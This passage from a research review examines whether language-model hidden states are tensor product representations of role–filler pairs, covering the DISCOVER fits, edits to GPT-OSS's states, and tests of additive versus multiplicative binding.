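Neither hypothesis is easy to refute, since both claim only that some subspace exists. LDA could miss a label that the model encodes nonlinearly, or in different directions for different templates. If LDA failed at every layer, the failure would be stronger evidence against a hypothesis if the same procedure succeeded on the hand-built network, where the slot subspace is known. The researcher should first rotate that network's states so that the label is spread over many numbers, as it probably would be in a trained model. Smolensky and colleagues show that their analysis still applies after such a rotation.

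### The nearest evidence

Smolensky and colleagues cite binding IDs as an example of the kind of structure they predict in a trained model. On their reading, each fact about where someone lives is a constituent, and the binding ID is its label. But Feng and Steinhardt changed the states only at names and countries, so their results don't show that "lives" or "capital" also carries the label. A name and its country can also have different binding vectors, whereas the constituent hypothesis requires them to have the same projection.

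The grid that Dai and colleagues found in 2026 comes closer in one respect, because all of a person's cities share an entity index. But those cities are separate attributes of one person rather than the words of one phrase.

Xu and colleagues traced their concept subspace through the layers of a model and found that its internal structure persists from the middle layers to the late ones. They studied the concept that a description refers to, such as the moon, and didn't test whether the words of the description share a label. Their work still suggests a useful addition to the LDA test: fitting the directions at one layer and applying them at the next. A label that the model keeps for later use should still be detectable at the next layer, while a by-product of one layer's computation might not be.

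For ordinary English, one could start with the shared subject–object direction, which Houghton and colleagues measured only for nouns. Applying it to "small" and "black" in "a small black cat" would show whether the adjectives fall on the same side as the noun. If they did, that would be only weak evidence that the words share a role label, because the direction may partly encode whether a verb has appeared.

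## Hidden states written as sums of role and filler pairs

Under the slot hypothesis, words that fill the same slot share one part of their states. A stronger claim is that a single equation, Smolensky's tensor product representation (TPR), gives the whole state. A researcher who knows which item fills each role could then calculate the state vector without running the model. Two studies from August 2026 tested how well the equation fits language models.

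### The equation

In a TPR, every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their outer product, f rᵀ, is a matrix that contains each number in f multiplied by each number in r. The code for a whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

T = the sum over pairs i of f(i) r(i)ᵀ

To allow for a code that is rotated or stretched within a model's states, McCoy and colleagues write T out as one long list of numbers, vec(T), and pass it through a linear map:

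h = W vec(T) + b

Suppose "cats" is [1, 2], "dogs" is [3, 1], the subject role is [1, 0] and the object role is [1, 1]. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" give

```
cats as subject   dogs as object   cats chase dogs
     1  0              3  3              4  3
     2  0       +      1  1       =      3  1

dogs as subject   cats as object   dogs chase cats
     3  0              1  1              4  1
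     1  0       +      2  2       =      3  2
```

Swapping the fillers changes only the second column. The first column stays [4, 3], the sum of the two word vectors, because both role vectors start with 1. If the role vectors were identical, swapping the fillers wouldn't change the code at all.

To find which word fills a role, we multiply T by an unbinding vector, whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. The subject's unbinding vector is [1, −1]. Multiplying the first matrix by it gives [4 − 3, 3 − 1] = [1, 2], which is "cats", and multiplying the second gives [3, 1], which is "dogs". This method recovers the words exactly whenever no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

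The equation can also be written without outer products. For a fixed role, W vec(f rᵀ) is a linear function of the filler, so

h = the sum over pairs i of M(role i) f(i) + b

where each role has its own matrix M. A transformer could produce such a state without multiplying any role vector by a filler vector. If one attention head copies the subject to a position and another copies the object there, the two heads' matrices play the part of M. The small model in which Li and Webb found the two query words in separate subspaces may have a state of this kind.

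### Fitting the equation to a network

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. It works like this:

1. Describe each input as a set of role and filler pairs.
2. Start with random values for the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b, and adjust them to minimise the squared distance between the equation's output and the network's real states.
3. For new inputs, calculate the state from the equation and put it into the network in place of the real one.
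4. Count how often the network still gives the right output.

They first tried this on small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The researcher has to choose the roles, and several choices are reasonable. The table shows five for a recurrent network that reverses lists.

| Role scheme | Role of M in "Q M Z C" | Output correct after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | Second | Rarely |
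| From the right | Third from last | Almost as often as with both ends |
| From both ends | Second, and third from last | At least 99.98% in each of ten runs |
| By neighbours | Between Q and Z | Less often than with both ends |
| No structure | Present | Rarely |

The best scheme depended on the task. Counting from the left generally fitted the copying networks better than counting from the right, and the opposite was true for the reversing networks. The scheme without structure also fitted well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. Counting from both ends worked for all twelve combinations of network type and task, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3%.

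### Full stops in seven language models

The next experiments used Gemma-3-27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20B, Pythia-12B, Qwen3-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues analysed the state at the full stop, the first position where the model has processed every word. For each layer they studied, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from that state. The decoders' accuracy was 100% for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", usually over 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and usually over 50% for sentences with varied grammar.

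They then gave the decoder states calculated from the equation. On the simple sentences, the decoder was again always right. On lists, roles that count from both ends did about as well as the real states. Using the word before each noun as its role did much worse, although that scheme has 301 roles instead of 12. On the varied sentences, counting from both ends also did better than grammatical roles, so the hidden state at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order.

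The decoder often did better with calculated states than with real ones, even though it was trained on real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 96% of the time with calculated states and 71% with real ones. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the real states follow the equation imperfectly and that the calculated ones remove the noise. But the equation is also given the correct words and positions, so it can supply details that the real state encodes only weakly or has lost. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that a successful fit can contain information that the network lacks.

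The decoder is also a new network, so these results can't show whether the language models themselves read the full stop in this way.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

McCoy and colleagues put calculated states into GPT-OSS to test what a language model uses. The model had to solve arithmetic problems such as "7 + -6 * 3", choose the valid conclusion of a syllogism, and give the output of short Python functions. It also had to make sentences passive, change them from past to present tense, and turn them into questions. It got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and over 96% on the other four tasks.

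The researchers replaced the state of every input token that varied between prompts, in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to produce its answer from the calculated states. They compared five role schemes, which differed in two ways:

- **What a state contains:** only its own token, or its own token and all earlier ones.
- **What the roles describe:** nothing, places in the word order, or places in the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in list x".

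The best scheme in all six tasks included earlier tokens and used roles that combine two places in the task, such as "the subject noun, as recorded at the object's adjective". With this scheme, GPT-OSS's average accuracy stayed close to normal in every task, and the largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, but McCoy and colleagues report further evidence that the number of roles doesn't explain its success.

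### Moving "clever" to another noun

If a state is a sum of pairs, a researcher can take one pair out and put another in. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", the edit changes the role of "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective:

new state = h − W vec(f(clever) r(old)ᵀ) + W vec(f(clever) r(new)ᵀ)

GPT-OSS should then transform the sentence as if "clever" had described the lawyer. The edit covers every state that the fitted equation predicts should change, including those at later words. It needs no second prompt, unlike ordinary patching, and it uses vectors that were not chosen for their effect on the output, unlike those in DAS.

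| Domain | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number, as in −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Code | Change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Code | Change which variable it passes to the function | 96% |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Language | Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
| Language | Move a relative clause | 95.8% |
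| Language | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |

The average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%, so some types not shown here did worse. Moving a relative clause is a demanding test because the verb inside it may have to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun. GPT-OSS made this change.

Editing only the state at the moved or changed token worked almost as well as the full edit for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over later tokens. On the passive and tense tasks, edits based on the sentence's grammar worked well, while edits based only on word order mostly failed.

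### Pairs that the fit has never seen

An equation that assigned an unrelated vector to each pair could still reproduce the states, so a good fit alone is not evidence of binding. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting, such as the letter C in third place. If the network combines letters and places in a regular way, the fitted vectors for C and for third place should still give the right state when C appears third. The network's own training included these pairs, so the test measures how it represents them, not whether it can handle new combinations.

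The researchers compared the results with a generous baseline that takes the leftover letters as given and guesses only their order. For a list with three withheld pairs, this guess is right one time in 3! = 6, or about 17%. The fits did much better than this for the full stops in all seven models and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. As a check, the researchers built networks with and without regular binding, and the fits generalized to new pairs only in the networks with regular binding.

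Arithmetic was the exception in GPT-OSS, possibly because the model starts multiplying while it reads the problem. A product depends on both numbers together, so a sum of separate contributions from each number can't express it.

### Four other methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that several common methods for studying networks work because hidden states are tensor product representations (TPRs). They fitted the TPR equation to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and used the fitted vectors to construct each method without training it separately.

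**Additive analogies.** Subtracting the state for "the doctor will help the student" from the state for "the lawyer will help the student" cancels the verb, the object and b:

difference = W vec((f(lawyer) − f(doctor)) r(subject)ᵀ)

The equation predicts the same difference for any other verb and object. Adding this difference to the state for "the doctor will see the patient" should therefore give the state for "the lawyer will see the patient". The calculated differences identified the right sentence at least as often as differences between real states did.

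**Linear probes.** A probe for the subject can approximately reverse W, multiply the result by the subject's unbinding vector, and compare the output with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so together they form a linear probe. For Qwen3-8B, this constructed probe was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors for search, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. In recurrent networks that reverse lists of numbers, trained probes did badly at some positions, and the constructed probes mostly did too.

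A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state by activating a few features from a large set. Zhang and McCoy constructed one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject", from the unbinding vector and the filler vector. They scored each feature by how often it was more active on a sentence that contained its pair than on one that didn't. The constructed features averaged between 95% and almost 100% in six models, while standard autoencoders, which learn features without being given the pairs, averaged between 73% and 98%.

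**Activation patching.** The model had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". To replace "linguist" with "actor", Zhang and McCoy ran the model on only one prompt and used the fitted vectors to calculate the difference. The table compares the scores of calculated and real patches across all layers and 14 token positions, where 1 means full restoration.

| Model | Correlation with real patches | Average error |
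|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

These figures are weaker evidence for binding than they appear. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so the calculation doesn't require distinguishing a subject from an object. A table of average states for each occupation might give equally good results. The effect also moves from the subject's position in early layers to the final position in late ones, so at many other sites both kinds of patch probably score near zero and would easily agree.

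### How well the equation fits

Zhang and McCoy report how much of the variation in the states the equation explains (R²):

| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Sentence embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Sentence embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Sentence embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

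They suggest that the fit is worse for language models because these models aren't trained to summarise a sentence in the state at its full stop, whereas embedding models are trained to summarise sentences.

Only three words vary in these sentences, so the 26–36% of the variance that the equation leaves unexplained must depend on combinations of words, such as a particular subject with a particular verb, unless the fitting procedure stopped short of the best values. The equation can also give every filler and role pair its own arbitrary vector, because it has 82 fillers with vectors of 256 numbers and three roles with vectors of four numbers. These R² values therefore test only whether a state is a sum of separate contributions from the subject, verb and object, not whether the subject and object versions of "actor" have anything in common.

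Zhang and McCoy tested this by withholding pairs, so that seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. In the three embedding models, average R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on sentences with these nouns in their new roles. They didn't repeat the experiment for the language models. For those, the relevant evidence is McCoy and colleagues' results with withheld pairs.

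### Objections and answers

McCoy and colleagues supply the roles themselves because they want to know how a network encodes structure, which is easier to study when it is already clear what it has to encode. An earlier version of DISCOVER, from 2020, learned its own roles in a small recurrent network. But if the researchers' parser labels a word as the object's adjective, a successful substitution doesn't show that GPT-OSS had worked out the same label. The edits are better evidence, because when they change the roles, the output changes to match.

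Both studies also use only sentences from templates or a small artificial grammar, and a short program could solve every task perfectly. They leave more varied text for later work, which McCoy and colleagues expect will require methods that find the roles automatically. The GPT-OSS experiments by McCoy and colleagues provide evidence beyond full stops and a separately trained decoder, but Zhang and McCoy's fits for language models still use the full stop, except in the patching experiment.

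On flexibility, McCoy and colleagues point out that many fits fail. The scheme based on neighbouring letters has 729 roles, against 21 for counting from both ends, and still does worse. Counting from the left and counting from the right use equally many adjustable numbers but often give very different results. The equation also makes strict predictions. With roles counted from the left, the states for four lists must satisfy

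h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z)

These failures show that the choice of roles matters, but they do not show that the network combines fillers with roles by a rule. The tests with withheld pairs are stronger evidence for that.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that a model calculates outer products. McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of the finished states and leave open how the network produces them. They also note that all the main rival schemes for storing symbols in vectors are special cases of their equation, so a good fit doesn't show which of these schemes a model uses.

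### Product or addition

In the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt tested by exchanging marks, the mark is added to the content. The two forms for a single item are:

additive: h = f + b(role)

product: h = M(role) f

When item and role vectors are added, moving any item from one role to another changes its state by the same vector, but when they are multiplied, the change depends on the item. In the example with cats and dogs, going from object to subject changes the second column of the matrix by −1 and −2 for "cats" and by −3 and −1 for "dogs".

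Adding role and filler vectors loses track of which filler has which role when one vector has to hold several pairs, because (cats + subject) + (dogs + object) equals (dogs + subject) + (cats + object). A purely additive code therefore can't explain how the hidden state at the full stop encodes who helped whom. Addition works in Feng and Steinhardt's prompts because each name and each country has its own state, which has to hold only one mark. A model could well add marks at individual tokens and use role-specific maps where it combines a whole sentence.

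The product equation can also represent addition. If every filler vector and every role vector contains an extra 1, their outer product includes a copy of each, and W can keep only those copies and add them. So when each state holds a single pair, a successful DISCOVER fit is not evidence against addition.

Four average states are enough for a first test: coffee and stone, each in the first and second box. Under addition,

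h(coffee, first) − h(coffee, second) = h(stone, first) − h(stone, second)

Houghton and colleagues ran the same kind of test by splitting noun states into word, role and interaction parts. The interaction was about as large as the shared effect of role, whereas a purely additive code would have no interaction. The interaction they found could come from a product of word and role, or from an unrelated vector for each pair. To tell which, a researcher could fit a linear map from each word's own part to its interaction part on some nouns and test it on others. The map should work on the new nouns if the interaction is a product and fail if the vectors are unrelated.

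If the filler vectors average to zero, a pure product gives every role the same average state, so a linear probe can't find a direction for the role that works for all words. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma-3 models represent who does what to whom. They therefore included a quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates of the state together, but their linear probes already recovered the role almost perfectly from the residual stream, even for pairs of nouns left out of training. This suggests that part of the state marks the role the same way for all words, as addition predicts. The state could still contain a product, because filler vectors with a common component would have the same effect. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) developed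 probes based on the product form itself, which suggest that separate linear directions may reflect one underlying structure.

The most direct comparison would edit the same states from the box prompts in both ways. One edit would add the average difference between two marks, and the other would apply the change that the fitted product predicts for each object. Both should be tested on objects left out of the fitting. If the second edit redirects the answer more reliably, the model uses the part of the binding that depends on the object. If they work equally well, the added mark is enough for retrieval, even if the states also contain an interaction.
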